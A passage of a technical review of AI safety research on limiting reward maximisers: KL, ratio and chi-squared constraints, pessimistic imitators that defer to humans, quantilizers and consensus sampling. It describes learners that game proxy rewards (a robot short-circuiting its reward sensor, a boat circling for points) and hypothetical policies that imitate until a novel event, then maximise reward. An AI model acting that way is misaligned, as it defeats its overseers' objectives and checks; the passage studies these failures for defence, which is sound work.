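| Base policy v. 20 nats | 88.7 v. 11.3 | 96.0 v. 4.0 |
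| 10 nats v. 20 nats | 82.3 v. 17.7 | 85.7 v. 14.3 |

### Which steps of the argument does the experiment test?

Cohen and colleagues break their theory into four claims. The first is that an imitator has to give some probability to things the demonstrator would never do, and the second is that a reward maximiser can exploit that probability. The third is that policies that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions. The fourth is that an imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour, above all in novel situations. They say the experiment does not support the third claim, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal. They consider the rest of the argument confirmed in practice.

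The second claim has good support. The first has less, because it depends on how often the real demonstrators fall silent. With a budget of 10 nats, the learner can be certain to do something only if β does it at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers in the training data keep saying nothing that often, so they infer that the learner is probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data. But Mixtral's demonstrators are, in effect, everyone whose writing it was trained on. Text from the web could easily include blank worksheets, unfinished scripts and transcripts with missing lines, so silence may be more common than it would be in a classroom.

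A perfect imitation could also have produced the same result. With 20 nats, a learner can always do something that the demonstrators do only once in 485 million conversations, so the experiment cannot show whether the learner amplified human behaviour or a mistake of the imitator. One way to find out would be to imitate a demonstrator whose probabilities are known, such as another program, and then calculate KL(π||τ) directly.

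The experiment includes no unprecedented event for the learner to wait for, and the researchers did not vary the amount of data used to train the base policy. It therefore tests neither the part of the theory about novelty nor Proposition 2.

### From Solomonoff induction to neural networks

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues partly address this by proving that computable approximations to it exist and that the constraint becomes similarly weak as the approximation improves. They also argue more broadly that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there should make people wary of systems that come closer to it. They cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate the same preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite more recent related research.

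The theorem requires the imitator to prefer short programs, but also to keep some weight on slightly longer programs that fit the data just as well, and it specifies how much. Training a network produces one set of parameters, not an average over every program, and nothing guarantees that the network gives "normal until E, then maximise reward" a probability near 2^(−Δ). The probability could be far smaller, or it could be larger, since language models readily continue all sorts of strange text.

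In the proof, ν′ can predict the learner's actions after the switch because it searches for a nearly optimal policy, however long that takes. Mixtral may not be able to do this, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the learner started a clever plan that Mixtral could not work out, each surprising step would add to the KL, and the total could soon exceed the budget. Continued silence would add little, because any language model can predict it. This suggests that current KL limits are weakest against behaviour that is easy to predict once it has begun, such as repetition, and stronger against complicated schemes. The protection against schemes may weaken as base models improve, because a more capable model would predict more of a scheme from its first few steps.

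Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak to show the full failure they predict. They trained a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations to choose tokens, and Mixtral is far behind the models of 2026. Stronger models could shift the result in either direction, because a better imitator would give less probability to many non-human behaviours, while a better reinforcement learner would find high-reward behaviour that needs less KL. A follow-up paper by Ebtekar and Cohen develops the theory with a different kind of learner and leaves experiments to future work.

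A proxy reward often carries over to new situations more easily than a model's predictions of normal behaviour do. Winning at chess or arriving safely can be scored in the same way after any sequence of moves or turns, including sequences that no person would have chosen. The learner can then recognise high reward in situations where β has little basis for predicting what the demonstrators would do. Novelty does not always create this gap, because the proxy is useful in a new situation only if it still means roughly what it meant before, and when that much carries over, the model's predictions sometimes do too.

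Another suggestion is to compare behaviour at several scales, for example by checking that each token and a summary of the whole conversation both look normal. If β were exactly τ, this would add nothing, because by the data-processing inequality the KL between summaries cannot exceed the KL between full conversations. It might help with a learned β. A next-token model gives a fairly high probability to a sixth empty reply after five others, but a separate model trained on summaries of lessons might give a very low probability to "the teacher never spoke". The summary model would still be an imitation, with its own errors that a learner could find.

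## Can the learner be held to what the trusted policy might do?

A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses about the demonstrator, so a single hypothesis with odd predictions can give an action some probability, which a reward maximiser can then amplify. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it, so a single leading hypothesis can rule an action out. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

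### Choosing the leading hypotheses

The imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis joins the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. A smaller α admits more hypotheses and makes the imitator more cautious. The set never has more than 1/α members. If m is the pessimistic imitator and θ is the probability that it asks for help, then after any history

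m(a) = min over leading hypotheses ν of ν(a)

θ = 1 − Σₐ m(a)

Suppose a delivery van meets a blocked road, α is 0.05, and the imitator has two hypotheses about what human drivers do.

| Action | Hypothesis A (weight 0.9) | Hypothesis B (weight 0.1) | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Turn round | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.3 |
| Drive over the pavement | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
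| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.2 |

Hypothesis B is in the leading set because its weight of 0.1 exceeds 0.05 times the total. A Bayesian imitator would drive over the pavement one time in a hundred. The pessimistic imitator never does, and it asks for help one time in five. That probability of asking equals the total-variation distance between A and B, as it always does with two leading hypotheses, because taking the minimum of their probabilities for each action keeps only the probability on which they agree.

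The answers reduce the disagreement. If the driver waits three times in a row in this situation, the weight of B falls to 0.039. B then drops out of the leading set, and the imitator stops sending queries about blocked roads.

It updates its weights only on actions the demonstrator chose, and the guarantees depend on this. If it treated a learner's actions as evidence about the drivers, a learner that kept behaving like B could push A out of the leading set and make the pavement available. The notation in the 2024 preprint by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues conditions on the whole history, including the learner's own actions, so a designer should take the updating rule from the earlier paper.

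### Why a KL limit now carries over

Suppose the trusted policy τ is in the leading set. The minimum over a set cannot exceed any member of it, so m(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action after every history. Hence, for any proposed policy π,

ln(π/m) ≥ ln(π/τ) for every sequence of actions, and averaging over π gives

KL(π||m) ≥ KL(π||τ)

Any policy within B nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within B nats of the trusted policy (Theorem 4 of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues). Designers could not get this guarantee from the triangle inequality, because KL divergence does not satisfy it. If the demonstrators would never do something, m gives it probability zero, and so does every policy with a finite KL divergence from m.

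The same argument applies to the programs that made the Bayesian imitator unsafe, which copy the drivers until some unprecedented event and then maximise reward. Such a program can raise an action's probability when the imitator averages over programs, but can only lower it when the imitator takes the minimum. If the program has enough weight to join the leading set, it will disagree with τ after the event, and the imitator will ask for help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

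All this requires τ to stay in the leading set. If τ has prior weight w, the probability that it stays there forever is at least

1 − α/w

To prove this, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda track the reciprocal of τ's posterior weight. It rises after some of the demonstrator's actions and falls after others, but its expected value never increases. It therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a game that never favors the gambler, and the chance that such a quantity ever grows k-fold is at most 1/k. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, and τ is safe as long as the reciprocal stays below 1/α.

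In the van example, with α at 0.05, the guarantee is 94 percent if the drivers follow A but only 50 percent if they follow B. To guarantee 99 percent in both cases, α must be 0.001 or less. A designer does not know w, since that would require knowing which hypothesis is true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it. They suggest starting with a long run of demonstrations and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which usually gives the true hypothesis a much larger weight.

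The theorem removes imitation error but doesn't change the KL limit, so a learner can still amplify rare things that the demonstrators do. The minimum does little to improve a TV limit, which allows excluded events even when the base policy is perfect.

### What it costs to act without asking

A learner held to m may have no good way to act alone. If the leading hypotheses agree on nothing, m gives every action probability zero, and any policy that acts has infinite KL divergence from m. A learner that always acts uses at least −ln(1 − θ) nats of its KL budget at each step. At the blocked road this minimum is 0.22 nats, so a budget of 10 nats would last for at most 44 such decisions, even if the learner sought no extra reward.

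Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore let the learner decline to act, preferably by asking a human. They suggest giving zero reward to any sequence that breaks off, to encourage the learner to act when it can. The zero reward also fixes a problem with the preprint's KL formula, which adds up only completed sequences. Without it, a learner could take a forbidden action, collect the reward and then refuse to continue, and the KL would not include that action. If a human takes over after a refusal, the sequence continues, and the designer has to count the KL of the actions the learner took before refusing.

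### How often does the imitator ask?

An imitator that always asked for help would match the demonstrator perfectly and save nobody any work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer. With n possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited lifetime is at most

s = n(24/w + 12)/α³

If the sum of θ cubed over all steps is finite, θ must tend to zero, but the number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of requests would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and 2 million in the first trillion. The exponent is 3 because the squared errors in the imitator's predictions of the demonstrator's choices have a finite sum, and the imitator learns only when it asks, so the chance of seeing a choice contributes another factor of θ.

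The method was tested on a toy problem in which the demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, she answers four yes-or-no questions for the team that finds one, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Clients like variety, so for each client and question she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client leaves for good after seeing strong evidence (a likelihood ratio above 100) that somebody is using the wrong probabilities.

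With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 random seeds, and no client left in any run. Only about three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked for help with about 4 percent of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading hypotheses gave a particular set of answers probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest.

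If the prior weights are equal, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubes in this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum cannot have averaged much more than 487, because θ³ is never larger than θ. The bound is evidently very loose here, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not know whether its dependence on α can be improved. The toy problem is also an easy case, since the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses and a computer can list them all.

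### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The main theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concerns the imitator running by itself, with the demonstrator stepping in when asked and no reward maximiser involved. It requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently to an action because of who chose it. Let A be any event in the first t steps, let p be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let q be the probability, with the imitator running, that A happens and τ stays in the leading set. Writing x for t²s/(27p), their Theorem 5 is

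q ≤ t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³

The total probability of A is at most q plus α/w, the chance that τ ever drops out.

The proof starts from a limit on probability ratios at each step. The imitator chooses an action by itself with probability at most τ(a), and the demonstrator chooses it on request with probability θτ(a), so together they choose it with probability at most (1 + θ)τ(a). At the blocked road, if drivers follow A, the van turns round 36 percent of the time, exactly 1.2 times the drivers' 30 percent. Over a trajectory these factors multiply. The limit on θ holds only on average, however, and a rare event might belong to just those histories in which the imitator asks unusually often. Allowing for this gives

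ln(q/p) ≤ (t²s/q)^(1/3)

from which the theorem follows. For fixed t and s, the ceiling on q shrinks roughly as 1/(ln(1/p))³ when p goes to zero, which is faster than the 1/ln(1/p) of a KL limit.

The constants are enormous, though. With two actions, a prior weight w of one half on the truth, α = 0.005 and 100 steps, the ceiling falls below 1 only for events with a base probability under about 10⁻⁹²³⁰. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any realistic rare event, and its value is in showing that some such guarantee exists in an environment that never restarts. The bound is much stronger for excluded events. If p is zero, q is zero too, and the event's total probability is at most α/w, or 1 percent in this example.

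Another theorem bounds the KL from imitator to demonstrator over t steps, given that τ stays in the leading set. The bound grows in proportion to t^(2/3), so the average KL per step goes to zero as t grows. The imitator is the first argument of this KL, which is the order that matters for safety.

### A reward-seeking agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter had earlier applied pessimism to a learner's beliefs about the world. Their agent keeps just enough of the most probable models of its environment to cover a chosen fraction f of its posterior, say 95 percent. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. Because a cautious agent explores little, it sometimes lets a mentor choose instead. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if that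 reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

The safety proof uses the same kind of switch as the argument against the Bayesian imitator, but here the switch protects people. For the true world and any event E, consider a second world that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation made before E can tell the two apart, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value r. An agent that keeps the second world in its set expects nothing from causing E, so it does something else or defers. If the true world has prior weight w, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

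1 − (1 − f)/(r·w)

Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, so the agent can model zero reward but never receives it. E must also be an event that a program can check within the time and memory allowed to the agent's world-models.

The theorem applies even if nobody can describe E, which is its great attraction for anyone worried about disasters they have not thought of. But f must be high enough for E, and how high depends on r, which depends on E. If r is one in a million and w is 0.1, a 99 percent guarantee requires the agent to consider all but a billionth of its posterior. A designer who cannot describe the disaster cannot calculate r, and so cannot calculate how high f must be.

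The guarantee applies equally to good and bad events. A van this cautious would also avoid delivering to a new street until a mentor had done so. The guarantee also covers only first occurrences. If a mentor has once jumped a red light and arrived sooner, the event "the van jumps a red light" has a precedent, and this theorem no longer prevents the agent from repeating it.

The agent need not stay close to its mentor in TV or KL. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns ½. However high f is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes sure that the coin is not fair. The TV between agent and mentor therefore approaches 1 as the trajectory gets longer. This divergence is desirable here because heads earns more, and it shows that an agent can respect precedent and still outperform its mentor.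 In the limit, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long either takes.

### Relying on a human

Both designs need somebody who can answer in time. A driver who must choose within half a second cannot wait for a reply, and doing nothing in the meantime may also be dangerous. Asking a mentor to act does have one advantage over having a supervisor watch and intervene. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though the mentor would never have taken those actions unaided. An agent that asks the mentor to act relies only on the mentor not choosing such a sequence.

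Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, so the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs. They show that in general any algorithm either constantly asks its mentor for help or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard online learner could learn, both the rate of asking and the regret (the shortfall compared with the mentor) can go to zero as the time horizon grows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoid the negative result in a similar way, by assuming that the demonstrator's policy is one of the hypotheses and has positive prior weight.

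*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) stresses that total regret over the horizon has to shrink. Most learning theory requires only that average regret per step shrink, which is too weak when mistakes are irreversible. A learner with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each step has an excellent per-step average, but it survives 10,000 steps only 37 percent of the time.

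Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also concede a loss of performance, because a limit that rules out radically inhuman behaviour may also rule out some superhuman achievements. They hope for results that are somewhat better than human and not catastrophic. The pessimistic base policy reduces performance further wherever the leading hypotheses disagree, because taking the minimum of their probabilities makes good actions less likely too.

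### Can anyone build one?

Nobody can compute a posterior over all programs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that their imitator becomes computable if its hypotheses are limited to programs that run in linear time, but it would still be far from practical. Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm for their agent examines every possible future up to a horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, it would have to examine more than 10⁴⁰⁰ futures.

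One obvious shortcut is to train a few networks on the same demonstrations from different random starting points and take the minimum of their predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think such an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant kinds of hypothesis. The proof requires at least one member to be right about the demonstrators. If all the networks are wrong in the same way, their predictions will agree and the imitator will not ask for help. Standard networks also give every action a positive probability, so the minimum is never exactly zero.

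Recent work on robots gives some support to this doubt. *Disagreement-regularized imitation learning*, or DRIL, penalises a learner when the ensemble's predictions vary more than they normally do on the expert's data. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) tested it on learners that draw their actions from a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded range. The ensemble's variance often stayed below the threshold, so the learners received an almost uniformly positive reward that gave them little guidance. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses an ensemble to decide when a robot needs its instructor, reports that the threshold is hard to set in advance. It adds a constraint during training that steers the ensemble's disagreement towards the chosen threshold. This may make the signal more usable, but the disagreement then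 partly reflects the constraint, so a designer can no longer treat it simply as a measure of the ensemble's ignorance about the demonstrator.

Another approach is to search for disagreement. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that stop when a candidate policy disagrees with a base policy. It turns the search for suitable candidates into multiple-instance learning, a standard problem in which a bag of examples is positive if at least one example in it is. Here the bag is a trajectory up to some step, and a positive example is a state where the two policies choose different actions. A deliberate search is less likely than a few random starts to miss a candidate that disagrees with the base policy, if the class of candidates contains one.

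The closest practical relative of the minimum rule comes from work on generative models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k)

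If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and it abstains after R failed rounds. For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability that the algorithm produces one of them is provably at most R times the set's average probability under the s safest models. This bound holds even if nobody can define the set and an adversary controls the other models.

With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole outputs. If hypotheses A and B are the two models, the probabilities are again 0.5 for waiting, 0.3 for turning round and 0.2 for abstaining. A second round lowers the probability of abstaining to 0.04 and raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.36, while the pavement stays at zero. The algorithm needs only samples and probabilities, which language models already provide.

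The drawback is that the method can abstain. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because they phrase things differently and the differences compound over a long text. If two models differ by a TV of 0.05 at every token, their overlap over 100 tokens could be as low as 0.6 percent. The safe models also have to be safe for separate reasons, which is doubtful when they all imitate the same people from the same data. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that adversarial control of the unsafe models sharply weakens the method, and proposes a variant that uses the record of failed rounds to identify and exclude suspect models.

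Kalai and colleagues use the rule to sample outputs, with no reward maximiser searching for weaknesses in it. A designer could use the average of the s smallest probabilities as the base for a KL limit. An output to which s of the models assign zero probability would then stay at zero, but if they assign it a small positive probability, the learner could still raise that probability as far as the KL budget allows.

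## Do other limits on distributions protect better?

A KL limit can still let a learner turn a small probability into a large one, no matter how pessimistic the base policy is. A limit on probability ratios prevents this, because no event can become more than k times as likely as it was under the base policy. The best-known way to impose such a limit is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program that must win money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

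### How a quantilizer works

The designer chooses a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the possible outcomes by proxy reward, keeps the best ones until their total probability under β reaches q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to β. Each outcome x that it keeps in full has probability β(x)/q, an outcome that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and every other outcome has probability zero. The quantilizer therefore makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it is under β.

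Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Nobody has to know what it is or write it down.

E_π[c] = Σₓ π(x) c(x) ≤ Σₓ (β(x)/q) c(x) = E_β[c]/q

If human drivers cause $2 of damage per trip on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $20.

When the cut-off splits no outcome, the KL from β is exactly ln(1/q) and the TV is 1 − q. For q = 0.01, these are 4.6 nats and 0.99. Such a policy can differ greatly from β, for example by always skipping a precaution that β takes 99 percent of the time. Yet an event that β produces once in a million trajectories can have a probability of at most one in 10,000. The same event could reach 38 percent under a general KL limit of 4.6 nats, and 99 percent under a TV limit of 0.99.

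In the example of the assistant and its satisfaction meter, a ratio limit of about 2.7 is enough for a proxy reward of 0.16. The probability of catastrophe is then 2.7 in a million, compared with 5.9 in a million under the KL limit that gives the same reward. The ordinary replies all score zero, so the quantilizer needs a rule for breaking ties. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, orders tied outcomes arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the probability at the threshold among them in proportion to β. The ceiling on catastrophe is the same either way, but sharing gives a KL divergence from β of 0.11 nats, while keeping an arbitrary part of the ordinary replies gives 0.98.

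A ratio limit also does much to contain the errors of a learned base policy. The Bayesian imitator gave the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of 2^(−40), and a KL budget of 28 nats was enough to make that behaviour certain. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise its probability only to about one in 11 billion.

All of this depends on applying the limit to whole trajectories, because ratios multiply from step to step. If the ratio can be as high as 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the ratio for the whole trajectory can reach about 21,000.

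### In what sense is it optimal?

No policy with the same largest ratio earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer. A policy could earn more only by moving probability to better-scoring outcomes, whose probabilities are already at their limit.

Taylor also proved an optimality result about hidden costs, which Carey restates with a proof. It assumes the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most h under β. If a policy's largest probability ratio is t, reached at outcome x*, then a cost of h/β(x*) there and zero elsewhere averages h under β and th under the policy. So the designer cannot guarantee an average hidden cost below th for that policy. Among policies guaranteed to average at most th, the quantilizer with q = 1/t earns the most proxy reward. If a policy can produce an outcome that β never produces, the designer cannot guarantee any limit, because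 an unlimited cost might fall on that outcome.

The designer still has to choose q. The guaranteed score is the proxy reward minus h/q, which for the assistant equals (0.06 − h)/q when q is between 0.1 and 1. If h is below 0.06, the guarantee improves as q falls to 0.1, where the assistant sends useful replies almost every time. If h is above 0.06, copying β gives the best guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares random choice to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable risk, and q depends on both.

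Carey considers hidden effects that can be good as well as bad. Suppose that nine in ten of β's outcomes have a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 9, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might pick only the harmful tenth and lose 9 every time. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer may drop the outcomes that made β's average acceptable. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit isn't, the quantilizer has a guarantee too, but the best one comes from either full optimisation or exact imitation.

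This weakens the case for using quantilizers to get good average results, but it doesn't weaken the bound on the probability of a disaster. The cost in that bound is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, so it is never negative.

### Tests of quantilizers

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study learners whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. Their quantilising agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

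Suppose a fraction c of the states is corrupt and, for every δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states offers a reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most c/(1 − δ), so the true reward per step averages at least

δ (1 − c/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √c)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt (c = 0.001), the agent loses at most about 0.06 of a maximum reward of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that agents that maximise observed reward can lose nearly all of it under the same conditions.

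The base distribution here is a uniform choice among states, not a trusted policy, and the agent is safe only because good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues show how much the base matters with an example in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. Softmax, a common rule that makes higher-scoring actions exponentially more likely, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while their agent picks each state with equal probability. But a quantilizer that started from a uniform choice among actions would fail as softmax does, so the example is better evidence for sampling among states than for ratio limits.

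The experiments used a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. A standard learner settled on the corrupt tile and averaged at most 0.03 in true reward. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, close to the 0.72 expected from a random choice among the five tiles. With one goal tile, it averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, below the 0.45 expected from a random choice between the two. The standard deviations were large, around 0.3 to 0.4 in most cases with more than one goal tile, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

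Carey's experiments used recorded human play as the base. In each of three simulated tasks, a network learned to imitate only the episodes with the highest proxy reward:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley quickly, and the proxy is how far right it is.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and the proxy is how far it leans.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's own score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

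A reinforcement learner trained on the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and had worse true scores than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theory would have predicted the best result in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden reward has an upper limit.

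Small samples may explain part of this. Carey had 380 recorded games of Video Pinball, so the top 1 percent is about four games. A network that copies the best episodes can also exceed the ratio limit, particularly when scores depend partly on luck. For example, a trader might lose money on half of all mornings and bet everything after one in 10,000 of those losses. If a day that starts with a loss can finish among the best 1 percent only through such a bet, then every losing morning in the recordings of the best days is followed by one. A network trained on those recordings learns to bet everything after any losing morning, which makes that behaviour 10,000 times more common, when the limit is 100 times. To keep the guarantee, a quantilizer has to rank complete plans, each with a response to every possible observation, by their expected reward.

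### When useful behaviour is itself rare

A ratio limit restricts good outcomes as much as bad ones. A learner can do something useful every time only if the limit is at least 1/β(useful), and at that limit the probability of a disaster can reach β(disaster)/β(useful). The limit therefore protects well only when the useful behaviour is much more common than the disaster under β.

If β sends a useful reply once in 1,000 and causes a catastrophe once in a million, a probability-ratio limit of 1,000 allows useful replies to become certain while keeping the probability of catastrophe to at most one in 1,000. A KL limit that permits the same change, 6.9 nats, would let the probability of catastrophe reach 55 percent. But if the useful behaviour is something people almost never manage, such as proving a famous conjecture, β might give it a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. A ratio limit loose enough to make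 that behaviour likely would offer no protection against any disaster more probable than that under β.

A good proxy can't remove this difficulty, because the quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring outcomes by the full factor whether they are truly excellent or only exploit the proxy. Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about cases in which exploits are rare and legitimate success is common. In a boat-racing game, one learner circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and scored about 20 percent more than a boat that won the race. They suggest that a quantilizer could give up that extra 20 percent and choose from many winning policies.

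### Best-of-n sampling

A simpler procedure, best-of-n sampling, draws n outcomes from β and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. An outcome x can be kept only if it is among the n draws, so the probability of keeping it is at most nβ(x). For n = 100, this bound is 100β(x), the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Best-of-100 averages a slightly lower reward than a quantilizer with the same ceiling on probability ratios, because in 37 percent of cases none of its 100 draws comes from the top 1 percent. If the reward is the outcome's percentile rank, from 0 to 1, best-of-100 averages 0.990 and the quantilizer 0.995. Drawing N outcomes and choosing at random among the best m comes closer to a quantilizer and keeps every ratio below N/m.

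When ties are negligible and every outcome is individually rare, the KL of best-of-n from β is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-100 has a KL of 3.6 nats. Best-of-60,000 has a KL of 10 nats, the smaller of the two budgets in the silent-teacher experiment. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 6 percent, whereas a learner limited only by a KL budget of 10 nats can raise it to 76 percent. Two policies with the same KL from β can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how they were produced.

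### Where chi-squared divergence falls

Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio instead of capping it, and its effects usually fall between those of a ratio limit and a KL limit. The table uses the assistant example again, with each constraint's budget just large enough to allow a proxy reward of 0.16. The last column keeps the same budgets but assumes that the meter gives no credit for useful replies, so only catastrophe increases the proxy reward.

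| Constraint | Budget | Catastrophe, useful replies earn 0.6 | Catastrophe, useful replies earn 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL | 0.11 nats | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.013 |
| Chi-squared | 0.31 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability ratio | 2.7 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

KL, chi-squared and ratio limits give similar results when the proxy rewards something harmless and common. Otherwise, the probability of catastrophe rises about 2,200-fold under KL and 140-fold under chi-squared, but doesn't rise under the ratio limit.

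### A guarantee about true reward

Chi-squared has another attraction, which is that it limits how far a proxy can mislead on average. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above zero. They measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. For any policy that never leaves the base policy's support (the set of states and actions with positive probability), they prove that

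true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under β, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from β to π can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under β times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the true reward must account for the rest. The same inequality, applied to a quantity that is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, gives the chi-squared ceiling on the probability of a rare event.

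If r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the unexplained part can contribute at most 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, but a proxy gain of 0.2 guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.125. The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

The theorem is correct, but r is hard to know in practice because a correlation estimated from ordinary behaviour doesn't reflect disasters too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the assistant's true reward equals its proxy reward except that a catastrophe has a true reward of −1,000. If β causes a catastrophe once in a million replies, the correlation falls to 0.17. A developer who checked 10,000 sampled replies would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe. The proxy would then appear to match the true reward perfectly, and the formula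 would set λ to zero.

The bound may also be unusable. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r there are environments in which some policy within the base policy's support improves both rewards, but no policy makes the bound's right-hand side positive. They argue from experiments that realistic environments often don't have this problem.

### Occupancy measures or chi-squared?

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced KL with chi-squared and action probabilities with occupancy measures, and their experiments make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. Besides the traffic and diabetes simulators, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, and a gridworld in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler so that all its tomatoes appear watered. In the fifth task, a language model was trained on a small reward model, and a larger one stood in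 for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and "occupancy" means occupancy of state-action pairs.

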